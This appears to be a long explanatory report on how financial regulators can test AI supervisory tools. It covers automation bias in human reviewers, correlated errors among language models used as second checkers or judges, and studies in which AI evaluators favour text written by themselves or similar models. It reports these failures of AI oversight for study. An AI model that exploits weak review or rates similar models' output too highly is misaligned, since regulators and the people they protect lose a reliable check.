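The tool for payment companies' assurance reports could have this effect, since a company it wrongly rates as compliant is less likely to get the examination that would expose the mistake. Prenio also describes an authority that is developing a chatbot to help staff treat similar cases alike. The chatbot is trained on past decisions in disputes between financial institutions and their customers. If those decisions overlooked a type of unfair treatment, staff who use the chatbot could keep overlooking it.

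CONSOB's methods avoid part of the problem because they are unsupervised, meaning they look for unusual patterns without learning from cases that officials have labelled. They can flag a form of insider trading that nobody has prosecuted. But an insider who buys modest amounts on a busy day may not look unusual. If officials investigate only the trades that the software flags, they won't learn how many such insiders it misses.

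Adding the results of random checks to the database makes tests fairer but helps training much less, because a check of 500 complaints finds a missed case only about every other year. Staff will find more training examples by checking complaints where misses are likely. They need to record why they opened each complaint so that whoever builds the next test can weight the random and targeted checks correctly.

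Regulators can also learn of missed cases from people who don't rely on the tool. A customer whose complaint went unread may write again or take the case to an ombudsman. The CMA uses AI to screen markets for illegal agreements between competitors, including rigged bids for public contracts, but it also offers rewards of up to £250,000 for information and lenient treatment for participants who confess. Whenever an informant exposes a cartel, the CMA could check whether its software had already flagged the relevant bids or prices. If the software had flagged only two of the last ten cartels exposed this way, its recall would probably be poor, although informants may be more likely to expose some kinds of cartel than others.

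## Whether staff catch the model's errors

Informants and random checks can reveal cases that a tool missed, but usually long after staff have acted on its output. Most regulators hope to catch mistakes earlier by having an official review the output. In two recent experiments, professionals missed more than half of the errors in the AI output they were checking.

### Accepting a wrong answer, and not looking

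Automation bias covers two kinds of error. In an **error of commission**, someone follows incorrect advice despite evidence against it, for example by pursuing a company over a flag that the auditor's report contradicts. In an **error of omission**, someone fails to act because the system gave no alert, for example when an examiner has customers' letters but moves on because the dashboard shows "compliant".

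Officials who review only the flagged reports can correct wrong flags but can't find problems the model missed. In the example of 1,000 assurance reports, even a perfect review of the 50 flags would leave recall at 75%. If officials wrongly dismissed three of the 30 correct flags, recall would fall to 67.5%.

The same problem arises within a single document when a summary leaves out an auditor's reservation, because nothing in the summary shows that it is missing. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, says omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent.

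The same review reports that human checking cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is one of the best results for human review, but a doctor who checks a note has usually met the patient and knows what the note should contain. A supervisor checking the summary of a filing they haven't read lacks that knowledge.

### Evidence from aviation and medicine

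Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in hospitals. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that people monitor an automated system poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. A pilot who is flying the aircraft and talking to controllers has less attention left for a gauge that the computer is monitoring. Similarly, a supervisor with 50 draft requests to approve and a meeting to attend has less attention left for checking each draft.

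Reliable systems can make staff less likely to catch errors. If a tool has been right 200 times in a row, checking the next output carefully seems like a waste of time. A presentation published by NASA argues that automating more of a task brings larger gains when the system works but worse problems when it fails, because people have lost track of the situation.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

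Experience helped, but the experts still got more than half of these cases wrong. The experiment used invented suggestions with an unusually high error rate, so its figures can't be used to predict what happens in a clinic. But it shows that people who do a task well alone may do it badly after seeing a wrong answer.

### Public officials and algorithms

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, doubts that governments should rely on human review at all. His 2021 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance and other documents that call for people to oversee algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by having someone click "approve". Others let officials overrule the algorithm, or demand "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

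Green argues that officials often misjudge when to overrule algorithms. London police judged facial-recognition matches to be correct at three times the real rate. American judges, by contrast, frequently rejected algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. Green also argues that requiring human review makes a faulty tool easier to adopt and shifts the blame for its mistakes to front-line staff, who had little say in choosing it. He would require an agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before using the tool.

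That is a much stricter condition than any regulator described so far has accepted, including the FCA, which would leave key decisions to people. But Green's evidence comes mainly from predictions and matches, and it predates current language models. An examiner can turn to page 31 and check whether it gives a capital ratio of 12.4%, but a judge has no similar way to check a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. His objection therefore applies more strongly to a tool that rates companies by risk than to one that extracts figures.

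Green also cites contrary evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a tool that scores reports of possible child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and found that staff overrode many of its errors.

Experiments in the Netherlands tested whether people defer to algorithms more than to human experts. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and were told that either an algorithm or an expert had made it. In two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

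This is selective deference, in which people accept advice more readily when it fits what they already believe. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern. It took place soon after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm, and the scandal may have made the civil servants more careful.

These results are less reassuring than they seem, because officials who follow wrong advice from an algorithm as often as wrong advice from an expert still let the algorithm's mistakes through. An authority would also find it hard to notice selective deference. For example, an examiner who thinks small payment companies are sloppy might accept a wrong flag on one of them but question the same flag on a famous bank. An authority could test for this by putting the same error in summaries about both kinds of firm.

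Even a careful reviewer may give some cases much less attention than others. *Meaningful human involvement*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a hiring manager who weighs one candidate's score, profile and answers, then rejects another with a click because of a low automated score. A supervisor who studies 50 flagged firms and clears 950 others in bulk is also reviewing unevenly.

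The ICO's draft guidance would require reviewers to understand a system's logic, outputs and limitations, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. That knowledge is useful only for the reports that reviewers open.

### When professionals check a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

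Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9% for the accuracy of their reasoning, and those given some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The second average includes three cases in which the advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, accuracy on the cases with flawed advice was only about 62%. Training the physicians and allowing them more than 12 minutes per case did not prevent the lower accuracy.

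In another experiment, 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician addressed all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the 2025 study by Biro and colleagues. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

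The medical reference service epocrates reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without any edits. Since they missed the errors in about two-thirds of the drafts, they must have edited some and left the error in. An authority can't use a log of officials' edits as proof that they checked the facts, because an official may tidy the wording of a draft letter to a bank and leave the wrong capital ratio in it.

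*EduPanel* (2026) reports a test in a field closer to inspection. Experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 51% of false positives and 40% of false negatives. When a rating was four points off, they caught the error 55% of the time, compared with 29% when it was two points off.

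Suppose officials at a regulator performed like these experts when reviewing 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong. They would catch 22 of the errors, miss 28 and dispute 95 correct outputs. Their manager would see 117 challenges and might well conclude that the review was working, though fewer than one in five challenges would be justified.

None of these reviewers worked for a regulator. A bank examiner whose letter will go to the bank's lawyers may take more care than a doctor in a simulation, but the examiner has longer documents to check and is less likely to find out later that an output was wrong. An authority would be mistaken to assume that its own catch rate is 44%, and more mistaken to assume without testing that it is close to 100%.

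### Source links and explanations

Many regulators' tools cite their sources so that staff can check an answer quickly. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how such links affect users. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After answering each question alone, they saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own.

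Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. However, there was a weakness in cases where the physician and the model disagreed.

| Situation | At least one passage seemed to support the model | No passage seemed to support the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, physician wrong at first | 93 of 121 adopted the right answer (77%) | 17 of 50 adopted it (34%) |
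| Model wrong, physician right at first | 8 of 23 kept the right answer (35%) | 23 of 25 kept it (92%) |

Physicians resisted 92% of the model's mistakes when the citations looked irrelevant, but only 35% when a citation seemed to support the mistake, giving up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, and the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random. Questions that have plausible support for a wrong answer may simply be harder. Even so, the difference is large enough to take seriously.

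A supervisor could easily run into the same problem. A tool might report that a small payment company broke the rules by reconciling its accounts weekly, and quote and link to a paragraph that requires daily reconciliation. The link would be genuine and the quotation accurate, but an exemption for small firms might appear 40 paragraphs later.

In research by Umerenkov and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), model-written explanations also made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, although the explanations contained errors. Jabbour and colleagues found that biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and that visual explanations did not restore it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, adds that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

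According to the NASA presentation, transparency should help people understand what an automated system is doing, but Green cites evidence that it made people worse at spotting a model's errors. Both could be right, since the kind of information matters. A pilot can check the autopilot against a display of the aircraft's actual speed, but a model's explanation of why a firm is compliant is more text from the same model, which an official would also have to check.

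### Experts who ignore good advice

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online crowd workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that these workers had little incentive to review the AI's advice properly. Automation bias was much weaker or absent among experts doing work that matched their jobs.

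Supervisors may be better at catching errors because they are experts with a professional interest in being right. But physicians in Pakistan and the United States missed errors in a language model's output even though they were doing familiar work. Expertise probably helps most when the official already has the relevant facts and least when the tool selects which facts to present.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' referrals to specialists, also examined whether physicians deferred to the chatbot. Physicians who had its help wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of physicians who did not. They evidently were not copying its assessments, but the similarity doesn't show how many of its mistakes they noticed.

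*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists using an image-reading AI changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 9.1% of 5,264 readings, more often than they changed a right one to a wrong one. A tool that is usually right can produce that result even if its users rarely catch its errors.

People also reject good advice. In Los Angeles, researchers gave caseworkers from nonprofit organisations difficult questions of the kind their clients might ask. Without help, the caseworkers answered 49% correctly. With chatbot suggestions that were right at least 96% of the time, they answered about 76% correctly, still well below the chatbot's accuracy.

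According to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health workers in New York were also selective, using only 19.4% of the drafts that an AI tool wrote for them. The tool drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so it gave staff more to review. A regulator whose tool summarised every filing, needed or not, could expect its staff to have more to review and to use few of the summaries.

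To measure how well staff check a tool, an authority needs to record how often they accept correct outputs as well as how often they reject wrong ones. An examiner who distrusted the tool enough to reject every output would catch all its errors but also discard everything it got right.

A test of whether staff catch the model's errors should report results by level of experience. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions sharply reduced the gains. New examiners may likewise benefit most from a good tool and be most affected by its errors.

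### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that professionals can work well with AI comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-supported screening in Sweden with standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to one method or the other between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software decided whether one or two radiologists read each scan and helped them detect cancers.

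The researchers then counted the cancers that screening had missed, called interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues define these as cancers diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports the share of cancers found at screening. The table's approximate cancer counts follow from these rates.

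| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | About 338 | About 262 |
| Interval cancers | About 82 | About 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In a Swedish trial, radiologists using AI found more cancers with no more false alarms, a far better outcome than in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The results are compatible because that experiment used deliberately wrong suggestions, while the Swedish trial used a working tool in normal screening. The trial measured how well the radiologists and the software did together, not how often radiologists corrected the software.

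The table also shows why missed cases should be counted directly. Radiologists with AI found about 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared later, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. A regulator's tool could likewise find a larger share of breaches by catching many more late signatures, while overlooking about as much missing money as before.

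Supervision lacks several of the conditions that made this trial possible. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the software never caused a scan to go unread, and it did not affect how a tumour looked. A missed cancer usually grows until a patient or doctor notices it, and a laboratory can confirm what it is. A weak recovery plan may never be exposed in this way. The trial also had more than 100,000 similar cases, while an authority may have 1,000 reports.

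Complaints come closest to meeting these conditions. An authority could have a person read all 10,000 complaints and let the tool decide only which ones get a second reader. It could then count the customers whose complaints staff dismissed but who won at the ombudsman within two years of the dismissal. That count would miss customers who gave up, but it would be something like an interval cancer rate.

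### Making review more reliable

One remedy is to have officials record their own judgement before they see the tool's output. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. But people who decide first may still defer to the tool. In 15 cases in the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians wrote down the right answer and then dropped it for a wrong one with a convincing citation.

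The written record is still valuable, because a colleague can review every case in which an official changed a judgement after seeing the output. But it takes time, since the official has to read and judge each filing before seeing that output. For routine filings, a shorter version might be enough, and it is one of the few ways to notice what a summary omits without reading the whole filing. Before opening the summary of an assurance report, an examiner could spend five minutes with last year's report and customer complaints and list what the summary ought to mention. If customers had complained about delayed withdrawals and the summary did not mention them, the examiner would have a reason to open the original.

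An authority can measure how well its staff catch the model's errors by planting some. It could alter 50 summaries over a year, send them through normal review, and remove any surviving errors before they affect a firm. If staff caught 22, the true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 31% and 58%. Half of the planted errors should be omissions. The authority should also put a few reports with known breaches among those the model did not flag. Staff will catch none of these breaches if they open only the flagged reports, however carefully they review them.

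Staff who know that some summaries contain planted errors also have a reason to keep checking. A warning alone does less. Green cites evidence that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify. Staff may learn to recognise the style of whoever writes the planted errors, but an authority could partly avoid this by reusing real mistakes the tool has made.

Under rotating unassisted review, each examiner would read some filings without the tool's output. This would keep examiners practised at reading them and let the authority compare assisted with unassisted work, though the comparison would take time. If staff read 100 of the 1,000 assurance reports this way, they would encounter only about four breaches, too few to show which method is better. Several authorities could pool their results, or a single authority could test both methods on old cases with known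 outcomes. Researchers have already used real past cases in a randomised trial of an AI assistant for American unemployment-benefit decisions.

All of these remedies take time, and managers usually buy the tools to save time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research showing that time pressure can increase over-reliance on a system, and that people are less likely to rely on it uncritically when they have to account for their decisions to others. This supports naming an official who will answer for each decision, provided that the official has time to check. FDA staff similarly described anything they couldn't double-check as unreliable.

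Staff can end up with less time to check a model's output even if no one decides to cut it. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public-sector workers in several countries, warns that rising expectations may absorb the time AI saves and advises employers to track workload as well as output. Suppose an examiner has an hour to check each of 50 flagged reports. If managers respond to the tool's success by assigning 80 reports in the same total time, the examiner has about 37 minutes for each. An authority that relies on human review should set a minimum time per report and assign fewer reports when staff can't meet it.

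## Whether a second model makes the same errors as the first

An examiner with 37 minutes for each report will miss things, and more examiners cost money. A second model could reread all 1,000 assurance reports overnight at little cost, but it will catch the first model's mistakes only if it fails on different reports. Experiments have found that leading models share many of their errors, even when different companies built them.

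### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose two checkers each miss a share p of the real problems, and their misses have a correlation of r. If r is 0, a miss by one is no guide to whether the other will miss the same case. If r is 1, they always miss the same cases. The share of problems that both miss is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

Suppose each checker misses 20% of problems. If r, the correlation between their misses, is 0, both miss 4% by chance. If r is 0.6, shared weaknesses add 9.6 percentage points (0.6 × 0.16), so both miss 13.6%. The second checker then finds only about a third of what the first one missed, although it finds 80% of problems overall, because most of the problems left over are also hard for it.

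In the example of 1,000 assurance reports, an equally good second model with an r of 0.6 would also miss seven of the ten cases the tool missed.

That assumes staff open every report that either model flags. A manager who wanted fewer false alarms might tell them to open only those that both models flag, but staff would then overlook more problems than with one model. With the same 20% miss rate and an r of 0.6, they would overlook 26.4% of problems instead of 20%.

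For larger panels that vote, statisticians calculate the **effective number of votes**:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of n checkers is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) unrelated checkers, where r is the average correlation between pairs of the n checkers. Five checkers with an r of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, unrelated ones. Adding more checkers with the same r can't raise that number above 1/r, which in this case is two. The number is not a prediction of how accurate the panel will be. The formula comes from survey sampling, where ten members of one household give a pollster less information than ten strangers.

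| Correlation (r) | Problems missed by both of two checkers that each miss 20% | Effective votes from nine checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 18.4% | 1.1 |

### What researchers have measured

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, which covered 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On the other, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

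These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they are not values of r, which measures how often the models fail on the same question. They are useless for a tool that only flags or passes a report, because two such tools that are both wrong always give the same wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues found that, on the leaderboard with 71 models, coming from the same company raised the share of matching wrong answers by only about two percentage points after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more, because the better two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even across companies. One pair, sold by Google and by a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no published connection between the two. An authority that had bought one to check the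 other would have received nearly the same answers from both.

Accurate models are hard to compare because they usually agree anyway. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) correct for this with a measure called CAPA, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, then divides by the largest value that difference could take. If those two models matched on 91% of questions, the score would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer. For yes-or-no decisions by two equally accurate models, it is equivalent to r.

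Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They also had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. The study can't show that similarity caused the higher scores, and its models date from 2024 or earlier. Still, an authority that lets one model choose between two suppliers' tools should check that it didn't favor a tool just for being similar to itself.

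*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives the best-known figure for a panel. Nine models from seven families read pairs of short texts and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "the bank repaid every customer" does not follow from "the bank repaid customers who complained". A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority's answer counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Two similar sets of items gave 2.35 and 2.48.

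When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated, only about one in 5,000 unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. The best single model beat the panel on the other two sets, though nobody could have identified that model without knowing the answers.

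Kohli uses the standard definition of effective votes, and a second method that doesn't assume all pairs are equally correlated gave almost the same number. The tasks are a weaker guide to supervision. Many items are ambiguous, and the sampling ensured that people disagreed on a good share of them, so an "error" sometimes means siding with a sizeable minority of readers. Ambiguity can't explain all the shared errors, because the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. But the texts are short, so the experiment doesn't test whether nine models would all overlook the same footnote in a 900-page recovery plan. The panel also included models as old as GPT-4o.

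A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 combinations of model and instructions to check labels on products sold online. It estimated that the panel was worth about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel did better than any of its members.

Newer models can be better checkers even if their errors are more correlated. If two models each miss 20% of problems and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both models will miss the same 10.4% of problems. If each misses 5% and the correlation is 0.6, both will miss the same 3.1%. The newer pair is much safer, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the models being better. The second model adds less than a buyer might expect, since the pair would miss only 0.25% if their errors were unrelated.

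### Running the same model again

The cheapest way to check a model's answer is to run the same model again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on legal documents in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*. They asked ten models whether contracts supported, contradicted or did not mention particular statements, such as that the recipient of confidential information could copy it. For 30 contracts, each model answered one such question twelve times, across four versions of the request.

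GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all twelve times on 28 of the 30 contracts, and six of those 28 answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 gave unanimous answers on 25 contracts, and only one was wrong. In a later test of four models on 93 further contracts, unanimous answers were right between 80% and 92% of the time, depending on the model. Taking a majority vote over three answers cost three times as much as using one and changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

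These results are a reason for caution about the BIS researchers' rule of keeping the differences that recurred in at least four of five runs. Changes between runs are more informative than agreement. On the 17 contracts where Claude Sonnet 5's twelve answers were not all the same, it was right only about half the time. An authority could sensibly send such contracts to an official, as long as it didn't treat unanimous answers as settled.

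Older models show the same pattern, sometimes more strongly. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered difficult science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Part of that consistency arose because the model favoured or avoided certain positions in the list of options, so the figure is probably too high for tasks without such a list. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), all three further runs repeated four of a DeepSeek model's nine errors and two of a Claude Sonnet model's eight.

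*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) provides a rough value for r between runs. When models had to follow paths through images, it reports agreement scores of 0.64 to 0.96 on which images they got right. If runs on filings were as similar and a model missed 20% of problems, a second run would reduce the misses only to between 14% and 19%. Reading a filing is a very different task, though, and an authority could measure its own figure in an afternoon.

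### Buying a model from another supplier

A second supplier's model can make many of the same errors as the first, although it should be more independent than a second run of the first model because another company chose its training data and methods. In the most recent study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses to each of 400 requests. The models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes. They made the same errors 7.7 times as often as expected by chance.

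Across all the leading models in the study, pairs from different suppliers had an average correlation of 0.42, and pairs of Google's Gemini models had 0.40. Changing the supplier evidently did not make the second model more independent there. It helped somewhat in *SynthAVE*, where the correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families.

Mistakes in the answer key may inflate these figures. Suppose 3% of the reference answers were wrong, and two models with unrelated errors were each right 95% of the time. Both would usually be marked wrong when the key was wrong, so each would appear to be right about 92% of the time, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels on ten weaker judges and found little, but those judges made so many errors that an effect would have been hard to see. The true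 correlation among the three leading models could be well below 0.56, but it is unlikely to be near zero.

The study suggests that combining leading models with small, openly available ones gives more independent opinions. The two groups had a correlation of only 0.07, and a panel of six leading and five small models was worth 3.8 independent votes. But the panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, because the small models were wrong so often. To catch missed cases, an authority would do better to use a small model to flag extra cases than to give it an equal vote, if staff have time to check the extra false alarms.

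An authority with several models could also improve on a simple majority vote. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, developed a method that learns which models tend to agree and when. In their example, models A, B and C vote 0 or 1. B and C usually agree when the right answer is 0 and usually disagree when it is 1. If A votes 0 while B and C vote 1, the majority answer is 1, but the agreement between B and C is a sign that the right answer is 0.

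With ten models, the method judged whether a passage answered a question with 91.2% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for a weighted majority vote. It gained about ten points on spotting toxic comments and six on faulty summaries. It learned from 1,000 to 3,000 unlabeled examples. Kohli had much less success, with the best stable method closing at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy possible if the judges' errors were unrelated. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the methods Kohli found stable don't model the correlations between judges. One method that did model them helped on one task but did worse than a plain vote on another.

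Better ways of counting the models' votes are unlikely to catch a breach that every model misses, because the report containing it gets the same votes as the hundreds of sound reports that every model correctly passes. Critique and debate are also unlikely to catch such a breach.

It is well established that models from different suppliers share errors on short questions and comparisons. One can reasonably infer that two suppliers' tools would also overlook the same breaches in filings, but this is less certain. The overlap could be even worse in supervision, because both models may receive their text from the same character-recognition module. If that module drops a footnote, neither model can find a shortfall disclosed there.

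### When the firm uses the regulator's model

A compliance officer may check a draft filing with the same model that the regulator will use to read it. This could easily happen, since many regulators use OpenAI's models, which the firms they supervise can also buy. The consequences for supervision mostly have to be inferred, but the formula gives a good idea of them.

Suppose companies' operations and draft reports contain 40 breaches, and the regulator's model finds 75% of them. Honest companies run the same model first and fix the 30 breaches it finds, so only the ten it missed reach the regulator. If the correlation between runs is 0.8, the regulator's run will find one or two of those ten. The model's recall, which was 75% on older reports, is now about 15%, although neither the model nor the regulator's procedure has changed.

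Customers are still better off than if only the regulator had used the model, because firms fixed 30 problems before they did more harm. But the regulator's check has become nearly worthless, and the small number of flags makes the industry look cleaner than it is. A different model whose misses had a correlation of 0.4 with the first model's would find four or five of the ten problems the first one missed. A regulator could ask firms which model they used to check a filing, then check it with a different one.

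If a firm drafts its filing with the same model that the regulator uses to review it, the model may rate the text too highly. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports this bias in simulated recruitment for 24 occupations. Candidates whose résumés came from the same model that assessed them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with résumés written by people. Models preferred their own text to other models' text less consistently, and GPT-4o showed no steady preference of that kind. Telling the assessing model to ignore who had written the text, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias against human writing by 17% to 63%.

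The effect looks smaller with newer models and when the assessing model has more evidence. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), eleven models wrote cover letters and nine of them scored the applications out of ten. When the assessing model saw only the letter, the most favoured writer gained an average of 0.45 points. When it also saw the candidate's CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points. The strongest preference for a model's own letters was then 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no preference for its own. Even so, in the worst pairing of models, about two of 25 well-suited candidates lost their places to less suitable ones.

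A cover letter is somewhat like the narrative in a recovery plan, and a CV is like the accounts behind it. If the comparison holds, a regulator can reduce the bias by giving its tool the accounts as well as the narrative. That would do little about shared blind spots, which are probably the more serious problem, because a tool that slightly overrates a plan's prose may still detect that the plan omits a subsidiary.

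### People, arithmetic and inspections

Defenders of AI checking can reply that people also make the same mistakes as each other. Two examiners trained on the same manual may both skip an appendix described there as unimportant. If both start from the same machine-written summary, they may both miss what it leaves out.

Kohli estimates that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three sets of items, about twice as many as the nine models. This comparison favors people because the majority of the same group decided which answers were correct, so any misconception most of them shared was counted as correct. An authority shouldn't assume that a second examiner is twice as independent as a second model without measuring both.

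The strongest alternative to a second model is a check that fails for a different reason. If the model that misses 20% of problems is paired with an equally good one, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the share missed by both is 13.6%. A check with unrelated errors would do just as well if it found only 32% of problems, so it can be quite crude.

For payment companies, the second check could be a few lines of ordinary software that compare the customer money a company reports with the balance its bank confirms. This fails if someone has falsified the bank's figure or the shortfall existed only between reporting dates, but confusing wording in the auditor's report doesn't affect it. An inspector can ask for the March reconciliations and find that nobody did them. A whistleblower may know about instructions that appear in no filing.

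Regulators can accidentally make their checks less independent of the model. If the arithmetic check takes its figures from the same character-recognition module as the model, a misread digit will affect both. Inspections are no longer independent if inspectors use the tool's ratings to choose which companies to visit, and the same model may sort the inbox that receives employees' warnings. An authority should choose some inspections without the tool and have a person read every message from a whistleblower.

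### Measuring the overlap on real cases

A regulator can estimate the correlation from breaches that it already knows about, provided the tools did not help to find them. Breaches from past inspections, whistleblowers and failed firms are suitable, and so are ones that staff have planted. Each model reads the reports separately, without seeing the other's output. Suppose there are 100 such breaches:

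| | Second model finds it | Second model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| First model finds it | 72 | 8 |
| First model misses it | 8 | 12 |

Each model misses 20 of the 100 real breaches. If their errors were unrelated, both models would miss about four of the same breaches, but they both miss 12. The correlation between their misses is therefore (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5. The regulator should use only real breaches in this calculation, because including sound reports would mix missed breaches with false alarms, and two models can share one kind of error without sharing the other.

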